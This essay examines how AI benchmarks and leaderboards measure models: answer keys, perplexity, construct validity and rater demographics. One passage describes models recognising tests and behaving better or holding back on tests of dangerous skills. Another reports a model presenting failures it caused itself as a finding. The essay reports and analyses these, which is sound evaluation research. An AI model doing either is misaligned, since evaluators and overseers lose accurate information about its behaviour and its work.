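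In coding evaluations, automatic tests serve as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a fault in real software and runs tests on its repair. Programmers screened the tasks before the benchmark came out, but OpenAI later found many that were flawed. It audited only tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the total, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that would reject working repairs. Some tests required details, such as the name of a function, that the task description never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower.

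An answer key can contain mistakes as well as conventions. Counting "between 3 March and 1 April" as 29 days is a convention, because another evaluator could reasonably choose 28. Labeling a photo of a dog "cat" is a mistake. An auditor can correct the mistakes but can only record which conventions the key uses.

Auditors who correct an answer key are checking it against facts, not just replacing the first panel's opinion with their own. In school arithmetic, anyone can redo the sum, and the result overrides the panel. In virology, the auditors have to rely on published evidence, which can change, and on their own reading of it. But they are still trying to get a fact about viruses right, and they could all be wrong about it.

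People's judgement has a larger role in choosing the items. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes how a test labelled "reasoning" might contain only arithmetic word problems, with no logical or causal reasoning. Experts should decide whether the items cover the subject, but the chapter reports that benchmark builders often skip this step and use whatever data they already have. With a perfect answer key, the count of correct answers would be right, but the test's name would still be misleading.

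### Berkeley's objection and the reply to it

Galileo held before Locke that shape, size and motion belong to bodies themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1623 that nobody can conceive of a body without a definite shape, size, position and motion, but that we might never have thought of colours or tastes if we had no senses. Locke's own examples, such as the bowl of water, rely heavily on how perception varies between perceivers or conditions.

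George Berkeley replied that size and motion vary too. In his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), he considers a mite's foot, which we can barely see. To the mite, the foot must look large, and to a still smaller creature it might look like a mountain, but it cannot really have all these sizes at once. Berkeley also supposes that we judge time by the succession of ideas in our minds. If ideas followed one another at a different rate in another mind, the same body would seem to that mind to move at a different speed. So if variation shows that warmth is only in the mind, it shows the same of size and motion.

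In his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley concedes that this argument shows only that our senses cannot tell us which size or colour of an outward object is the true one, not that the object has no size or colour. He has other arguments for the stronger conclusion, but the weaker one is enough against Locke, because Locke wanted to treat size and colour differently.

The usual reply is that variation in size and speed follows rules. A door 2 metres high fills an angle of about 0.2 radians from 10 metres away and 0.1 radians from 20 metres, and a viewer at either distance can multiply the angle by the distance to get 2 metres. A passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second sees a car pull ahead at 10, while someone on the platform sees it pass at 40, and each can calculate what the other sees. Galileo similarly thought that when an oar looks broken where it enters the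 water, we should look for the physical cause of the appearance. Once we know how water bends light, we can work back from the bent image to a straight oar.

According to this reply, a speed is definite once somebody has stated what it is relative to. It depends on a frame of reference but not on anyone's opinion, and a camera on the platform would record the same 40 metres per second. Berkeley notes that the same length is one, three or thirty-six, depending on whether the mind considers it in yards, feet or inches. He meant this to show that number depends on the mind, but the example also fits the reply, because the number is definite once the unit is stated and can be converted to other units by multiplying.

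An accuracy score is objective once the test conditions are stated. "Scored 80% on these 400 items, with this key, prompt, harness and limit" is as objective as "moves at 10 metres per second relative to the train". Two laboratories that report 80% and 74% for the same model may both be right because they tested it under different conditions, and the difference doesn't make accuracy a matter of taste.

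Scores usually can't be converted from one frame to another. Multiplying by 36 converts yards to inches for any object, but no formula can convert a score on the original GSM8K to a score on the new version, because two models that each made 45 errors on the original made 17 and 2 on the new one. Switching harnesses causes a similar problem, since a switch may help one model a lot and another only a little.

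An evaluator can sometimes use an assumption about the model to work out what share of the questions it can answer without guessing. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 80% means that k is about 73%. But the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter points out that many language models pick certain positions more often, such as option A or the last option. A model like that gains or loses marks depending on where the right answers are placed, so the formula gives the wrong k.

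In most cases, then, the evaluator has to go back to the model, whereas the traveller on the train can work out the car's speed relative to the platform without repeating the journey. If the laboratory has kept the full replies, it can easily apply a new key to them. A new prompt or harness means running the whole test again, which may be expensive, and is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

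### Perplexity, a score without a rater

One widely used score needs no one to write questions or decide which answers are right. Before developers train a language model to act as an assistant, they train it to predict text. This first stage is called pretraining, and its result is a base model. To test a base model, a program shows it a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over N tokens, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

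loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every actual token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity would be 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four tokens. Lower is better for both measures. The text provides the answer key, since the right answer is whatever token comes next.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed this measure as a yardstick for the whole industry. He thinks modern AI's capabilities come mainly from training a good predictor of text, or equivalently a good compressor. The two are equivalent because a token takes fewer bits to store when the predictor gives it a higher probability. He suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour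 well enough.

He also published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

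People made several choices before there was anything to plot, including how to cut text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a text add up to 800. If a laboratory's software cuts the text into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.8 and the perplexity about 2.2. If it cuts the text into 800 tokens, the loss is 1.0 and the perplexity about 2.7, though the model predicted the text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

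The reply to Berkeley works here. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.2 in both cases, so anyone who knows the token counts can convert between the figures.

The choice of text is harder to undo, since no formula converts a model's loss on one company's code into its loss on another's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his warning that each laboratory measures loss on its own data in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily by making one shared dataset. That seems right, and the dataset would be a convention that laboratories agree to use, like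 the standard metre.

Kaplan's main objection to loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is about its relevance. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures he cites. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

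OpenAI's own data suggest the same. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties with his proposal, so the two disagree more about how much a limit on loss could achieve than about the facts.

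In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability rises when perplexity is held fixed, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed. The estimate was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. So although the choice of text rules out comparing one company's perplexity with another's, it may matter much less for some other uses of the measure.

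A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones are possible, and a company might have honest reasons to train on a different objective, such as predicting several tokens together. Larsen and colleagues admit that what counts as gaming may be quite unclear. They still favour the proposal as one measure among several, provided a reasonable third party decides such cases.

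Even a score that needs no rater would need someone to settle disputes once anyone enforced it. Perplexity is about as free of opinion as a language model score can be, but people still have to agree on the text and the units. A low perplexity also doesn't by itself show whether a model is dangerous or useful. To argue that question, Kaplan had to use a capability index, which relies on tests for which people wrote the questions and answer keys.

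## Whether measured scores carry over to other settings

Suppose an accounting firm reads that a language model answered 400 of 500 tax questions correctly, or 80%. The firm wants to know how well the model would answer questions from the firm's clients, which will differ from the test questions. The clients write long emails, leave out facts that matter and sometimes ask about the wrong tax.

Anyone who goes from the score to a conclusion about clients is relying on some of these claims:

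- Repetition: another run of the same test under the same conditions would give about 80%.
- Prediction: the model would get about 80% on 500 new questions of the same kind.
- Ability: the model can answer tax questions.

A model that gets the same score every time it takes a test may not do as well on new questions or in real work. If the test's 500 questions and answers were in its training data, it might get 80% on every run but only 55% on new questions. A model that gets 80% on new exam questions may still do badly with clients, because exam questions supply every fact the answer needs and clients may leave some out.

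An evaluator can check whether a score repeats by running the test again. Whether the score predicts performance on other problems depends on the choice of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Claims about ability raise a further difficulty, because it isn't obvious what it means for a model to be able to do something.

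### What it takes to have an ability

A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define abilities similarly. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent. An ability defined this way is what Locke called a power, and the model has it between tests as well as during them.

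They explain what the definition requires with the example of Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he gets one vase right, he may have been lucky, so we would want to see him get many right. Similarly, a program that picks every word at random will occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. How reliable a model must be depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, an evaluator may worry about a single success.

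Kevin might also fail despite having the ability, because the room is dark or he is distracted. Language models often fail for similar reasons. Asking a model to reason step by step can raise its score a lot, and Harding and Sharadin think it is natural to say that the prompt brought out an ability the model already had. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, unless the evaluator has tried hard to get it to succeed.

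This suggests a simple definition: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think many machine learning researchers work with this definition, but they reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Kevin's success could also be a coincidence if he only sorts worn vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries in the test all happen to be worn.

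BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that simple shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the sentences shared enough words, could explain most of its success. BERT did much worse on new items they wrote for which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

To support the claim that a model can answer tax questions, an evaluator would want it to succeed on many questions, including some written after its training ended and some where an obvious shortcut fails. Testing the model with several prompts would also help. Research on its inner workings could add another kind of evidence by checking whether the model represents the facts a correct method would need.

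The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained function, and treat the prompts, the sampling settings and the rest of the harness as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest counting whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. The accounting firm is probably buying a finished product whose harness it can't change, so it needs to know what the whole product can do, even if a researcher comparing trained models would define the model differently.

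### Networks and arguments

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer, because nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They call such a trait a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of that construct.

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers often check part of such a network by measuring correlations. If a test measures mathematical reasoning, its scores should correlate much more with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning than with scores on a French vocabulary test.

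Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. He wanted evaluators to weigh all the evidence in a single judgement, including what happens when people act on the scores. Michael Kane made this more practical. Evaluators should write down the steps that lead from the score to the conclusion and then look for evidence for each step. For the accounting firm, the argument might look like this:

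| Step | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model answered 400 questions correctly | An audit of the answer key and the marking program |
| Generalisation | It would do about as well on similar questions | Random selection of the items, a standard error, several prompts |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on clients' emails | A trial on real emails |
| Decision | The firm should use it | The cost of its mistakes, compared with those of the current staff |

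An advantage of Kane's approach is that a modest claim needs little evidence. An evaluator who reports just that the model scored 80% on this test has to defend only the first row. The weakness is that the evaluator chooses which steps to write down and can leave out the doubtful ones. Correlations are harder to manipulate, but they have a different problem when comparing AI models.

Language models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tend to do better on nearly every test, so scores in mathematics correlate with scores in French even if the two abilities have little to do with each other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. A high correlation between two reasoning tests is therefore poor evidence that they measure the same thing. To find out whether they do, researchers need to compare models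 of similar size or adjust for size statistically.

### How often benchmark builders give evidence

Bean and colleagues checked how much of this benchmark builders do. They started from 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read what remained. They kept 445 articles, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

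About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The 53.4% figure is probably too high, because it counts articles that offered any evidence, which could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier benchmarks did. On Kane's view, the figure for realistic settings is more worrying, because people who quote a benchmark nearly always want to extrapolate from it.

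These percentages also depend on raters. Pairs of reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Another team of experts might well have reached somewhat different percentages, though they probably wouldn't have found that most articles used statistical tests.

### Predicting one test from others

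If a test measures an ability, its scores should help predict scores on other tests that need the same ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used this idea to compare ways of estimating abilities from benchmark scores. Social scientists use latent factor models, which explain correlations among many scores by a few hidden traits. When these are applied to language models, the trait they find is often model size rather than an ability. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from model size but don't account for measurement error, so the estimated abilities fit the known benchmarks too closely and are hard to interpret.

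Kearns combined the two into a chain:

size → abilities → benchmark scores, plus error

This method lets a model's size influence its abilities while treating size and ability as distinct, and it allows for noise in how benchmarks measure those abilities. On results from the Hugging Face leaderboard, it fitted the scores better than latent factor models did, after a penalty for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

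The 2025 study *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* described what each question demands instead of looking for patterns in the scores. Its 18 rubrics cover demands such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, and a language model rated every question on each of them. Comparing these ratings with an AI model's results shows the level of each demand at which the model starts to fail. If a model answers most questions at level 2 for reasoning correctly and fails most at level 4, it will probably fail a new question at level 4, whatever the subject.

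In a test with 15 language models and 63 tasks, researchers predicted whether a model would get an individual question right. Their predictions were better than those of two alternatives that learn directly from the text of the questions. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had never seen, which matter most for whether scores carry over to other settings.

Both studies give evidence that some results generalise beyond the items that produced them. But they predict test scores from other test scores, and all of the tests consist of self-contained questions with known answers, so they are much weaker evidence of how a model would perform with the accounting firm's clients. A factor can also predict scores well without it being clear what ability it represents. One that predicts scores on logic puzzles might be logical reasoning or skill at following long instructions,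 and someone has to look at the questions to decide.

### When benchmarks and work disagree

Several groups have built benchmarks from professional tasks to make extrapolation easier. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and the Remote Labor Index consists of projects freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to go along with practical usefulness. But each task comes with complete instructions at the start, whereas people at work go back and forth about what they want and have to keep their employer's policies in mind. The reviewers conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI can take over whole jobs.

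Results on such benchmarks can also fail to carry over to a different version of the same benchmark. Mercor, the company that made APEX-Agents, publishes scores for five models on the original GDPval and on its own extended version:

| Model | Original | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
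| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Harder tasks could explain a general fall in scores, but not why Fable 5 went from last to first. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks, or the new tasks may need different skills, and the scores alone don't show which. Either way, a buyer choosing the top-ranked model would have picked a different one using the extended version than using the original.

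Making a test more like real work usually means relying on human raters again. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% marked at least some answers by exact match with a key, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A program can't mark a floor plan or an animation by matching it to a key. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of the projects, against 2.5% for the best AI agent when the benchmark came out. That is a large improvement on realistic work, partly due to better harnesses, but each pass depends on a person's judgement. In GDPval, experts choose between the AI's work and a professional's. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether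 these experts judge as a paying customer would or go by superficial features.

Test scores may also overstate usefulness for a more general reason. In its *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation group METR tried to reconcile two results. Its tests suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour. But in METR's trial with experienced programmers, AI tools slowed them down, even though many of their tasks were about that long. METR hypothesized that models are better at tasks a program can mark, and that people often give them other kinds. The model is old, but the argument applies to any test that includes only what a program can check.

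OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

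In a similar study that Epoch ran a month earlier, the leading models at the time also averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is the share of rubric items that the work satisfied. A model that scores 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items it satisfies may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do, so the average covers only work that models still found difficult.

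The 17-point gap may mean that Fable 5.2 is better at this kind of work in a way the index doesn't capture. An index can hide such differences because it combines strengths in different areas. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows this for the previous generation, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software by 164 to 167. The index and the rubric also use different units, so a small gap on one could correspond to a large gap on the other.

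Alternatively, part of the gap may come from the graders. Epoch AI called this kind of evaluation "subjective" when one of its researchers first tried to automate his own job. If Epoch's staff like the way Fable 5.2 writes and lays out charts, an organisation with different preferences might see a much smaller gap.

The examples in the October study include both kinds of mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone who checked the records would agree that this was wrong. Fable 5.1 drew a chart that Epoch's reviewers found cluttered, but a different reviewer might have judged it less harshly.

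The two readings could both be partly right. Epoch could find out how much each contributes by asking outside graders to score the same work without knowing which model produced it, and by looking separately at the rubric items that concern plain errors. If the gap stayed near 17 points on those items, taste would be an unlikely explanation. More tasks would also help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October study used 11, and with so few, two or three tasks can account for most of a difference. Having the models do the grading would not help much, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

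### Tests that a model recognises

A result may also fail to carry over because the test changed how the model behaved. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Test conversations often differ from real ones, for example because they involve companies with made-up names or present a temptation to break the rules that is too convenient to be realistic. A model that notices such signs may behave differently than it would in real use.

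Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2% of the conversations that it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. It recognises three-quarters of the conversations in an evaluation, but mistakes only 5% of its conversations with users for tests. The evaluation will then find

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

whereas the rate among users will be

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

The 4% is accurate, and every scorer who applied the rule to the same transcripts would agree on it, but it is the wrong number to use for drawing conclusions about users.

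Measuring instruments in other fields can also change what they measure. A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, but a physicist who knows the heat capacity of both can calculate the tea's original temperature. To make a similar correction, an evaluator would need to know how often the model recognises a test and how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one, and both are hard to find out. The model sometimes mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

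Awareness affects tests of ability differently. Harding and Sharadin define a model as having an ability if it would succeed when it "tried". A model that holds back during a test of dangerous skills will score low but still have the skills, so the evaluator learns only that it did not succeed this time. High scores are less of a problem, since a model without a skill usually can't fake a correct answer to a difficult question.

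Evaluators can reduce the effect by building tests from real conversations or by checking a sample of the model's behavior after release. These checks are most useful for traits such as honesty or caution, where people want to know how the model behaves with users. They can also catch changes that standard tests miss. For example, some models trained to sound warmer keep their usual test scores but make more mistakes in conversation.

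### What the firm can conclude

The exam score is almost guaranteed to be the same whoever runs the marking program, because the program always applies the same key. Nothing similar guarantees that the model will do as well on clients' emails. To find out, the firm could have the model answer 100 emails that clients sent last year, with the names removed. If a tax specialist found 68 of the answers correct, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to 77%, so the exam score of 80% would overstate the model's accuracy on this work. The specialist is a rater, but on most points she is judging the answers by what the tax rules require, and a colleague could show her that she had made a mistake. The firm would need to repeat the trial if its clients or the product changed much.

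## Perceived helpfulness and who is doing the rating

If the accounting firm asked its clients to rate the model's emails, instead of having a specialist check them, it would be measuring perceived helpfulness. The result could change with the clients even if the model stayed the same. Most of the evidence on how much it changes comes from experiments in which people compare two models' replies.

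### From votes to a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known public website for such comparisons. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes don't count towards the ranking if the visitor already knew the names. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

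Comparisons avoid one problem with rating scales, since a rater who scores everything low still has to pick a winner. But a vote shows only which reply the voter preferred, not whether either was any good. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard where users can also answer "both good" or "both bad", but the ranking counts either answer as a tie.

The obvious way to rank models is by the share of votes they win, but this is unfair if some models face weaker opponents. Most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula that statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of X beating Y depends only on the difference between their strengths:

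P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_X − β_Y))

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Leaderboards usually convert these to the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time and a lead of 400 means about 91%. Only differences matter, so Scale AI could set the model Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Scale AI's ranking with 1,113 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1,094. These scores imply that GPT-5 Chat would beat Maverick about 66% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only about 53% of the time.

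To allow for ties, statisticians add a number ν (the Greek letter nu), which is larger when voters are less decisive. If η measures X's lead over Y, then

P(X wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(Y wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν, so that the three probabilities add up to 1. If ν is 2, two equally good models tie half the time and win a quarter each. If X has a lead of 0.5, X wins 39% of comparisons, ties 47% and loses 14%.

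The lead can also depend on who is voting. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use this equation:

η = (θ_X − θ_Y) + (u_X − u_Y) / √3

Here θ is a model's overall strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnic and political groups. Suppose models X and Y have the same overall strength, but for one kind of voter the adjustments add up to +0.3 for X and −0.3 for Y. If ν is 0.22, which means equal models tie about 10% of the time, X wins about 60% of these voters' comparisons and loses about 30%. A ranking without the group terms would show the two models as equal.

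### How the mix of voters picks the winner

Suppose 65% of group A and 40% of group B prefer model X to model Y, and nobody votes for a tie. If 70% of the votes come from group A, X's share is

0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 57.5%

If only 30% come from group A, it is

0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40% = 47.5%

On the Elo scale used in chess, X has gone from a lead of about 53 points to a deficit of about 17, although the models and the raters' preferences are the same. X wins whenever group A casts more than 40% of the votes.

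Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Ten million votes from the first crowd would give a very precise estimate of 57.5%, which would still be wrong for the second crowd. A leaderboard's confidence intervals account only for chance variation among voters of the same kind.

People who vote on these sites are not a random sample of the public. Scale AI, which restricts its leaderboard to verified users with one account each, reports that their median age is 31, 88.6% have a college degree and 7.4% are 55 or older. Having few older voters hardly matters if older and younger people prefer the same models.

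### What HUMAINE found

Petrova and colleagues investigated this in a project called HUMAINE, for which they recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They sampled from 22 groups, defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each. One person could belong to several groups, for example as a young Hispanic Democrat, and the group terms in the equation help separate these influences. The researchers then weighted the results to match census figures.

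Participants chose a topic and had to exchange at least three rounds of messages with two models. The software sent each message to both models at once and showed the replies side by side. Participants then picked a winner or a tie on four criteria: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The order below it depended on who was voting, especially on their age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age. It ranked fifth among Americans aged 55 or older and tenth among British people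 of that age.

Some of the 2.8 is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart and a few votes could move one of them several places. But noise should affect the figures for politics and ethnicity at least as much, since those divide participants into more, smaller groups. The larger figure for age is therefore hard to explain by chance.

The study also found a lot of agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on all five questions in the results, although DeepSeek-V3 is listed in the paper's discussion as the leader on communication style. Choosing Gemini from the overall ranking would have suited most of the groups, but young Americans preferred Magistral.

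Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. This is probably because their conversations gave them little evidence about trust, ethics and safety. About 71.5% were requests for information, and two models can both answer a cooking question politely even if only one of them would give dangerous advice about medicines. The ties are therefore only weak evidence that the models were equally trustworthy.

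All three researchers work at Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, and they recruited through it. Prolific benefits if evaluators conclude that they need large, carefully balanced samples. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the researchers have published their data, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Evidence that groups agree

Another large study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), found very little difference between groups of raters. It used 2,262 short dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit the fear to a worried team. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better of two actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Men, women, English raters and American raters each chose the assertive action 49% of the time. Across age groups,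 the figure varied only from 48% to 51%. The largest gap between age groups was for empathy, where raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and older groups 41% or 42%.

These averages could hide disagreement about particular dilemmas. If one group picks the assertive action in the first 50 of 100 dilemmas and another group picks it in the last 50, both have a rate of 50% but disagree on every dilemma. The raters were also judging what a person should do, not which of two AI replies was more helpful. Two people may agree that the manager should stay calm but disagree about whether a page of advice on it is too long. Both this study and the one by Petrova and colleagues drew mainly on people in the US and UK, so neither shows much about the rest of the world.

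The two results are compatible if the importance of group membership depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between people who label text, found that it does. Gender, race, age and politics often affect judgements of whether a message is toxic or hateful, but they don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Moral values predicted judgements of offensiveness better than where people lived or their cultural background did.

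Much disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent rather than from differences between groups. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. At that rate, two people with the same tastes would disagree about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who finds that a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old disagree on 30% of comparisons should therefore compare that figure with how often each would disagree with themselves.

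So an evaluator can't assume either that demographic groups will differ or that they won't. Inferring an individual's preference from a group's average is also a mistake, because if 65% of a group prefer X, 35% don't.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Participants in HUMAINE found it easier to choose between models on communication style than on task performance. They rated models as tied on style in 17% to 20% of comparisons, depending on their age, but on task performance in 32% to 39%. Style may therefore influence overall votes more than voters realise.

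Longer replies win users' votes much more often. On Scale AI's leaderboard, a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred replies with richer formatting, such as headings and lists, and tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but notes that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

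Leaderboards try to correct for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. For length alone, it is

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_X − β_Y + γz))

z = (length of X's reply − length of Y's reply) / (sum of the two lengths)

A program estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths from the votes. Because z is the difference in length divided by the sum of the lengths, a 20-token difference counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) than between replies of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02). Li and colleagues included headings, bold text and lists in the same way, but found that length had the largest effect.

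The corrections change the models' rankings. In 2024, they moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Scale AI's leaderboard a year later, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Arena has since also begun correcting for the number of emojis and how positive or negative a reply sounds.

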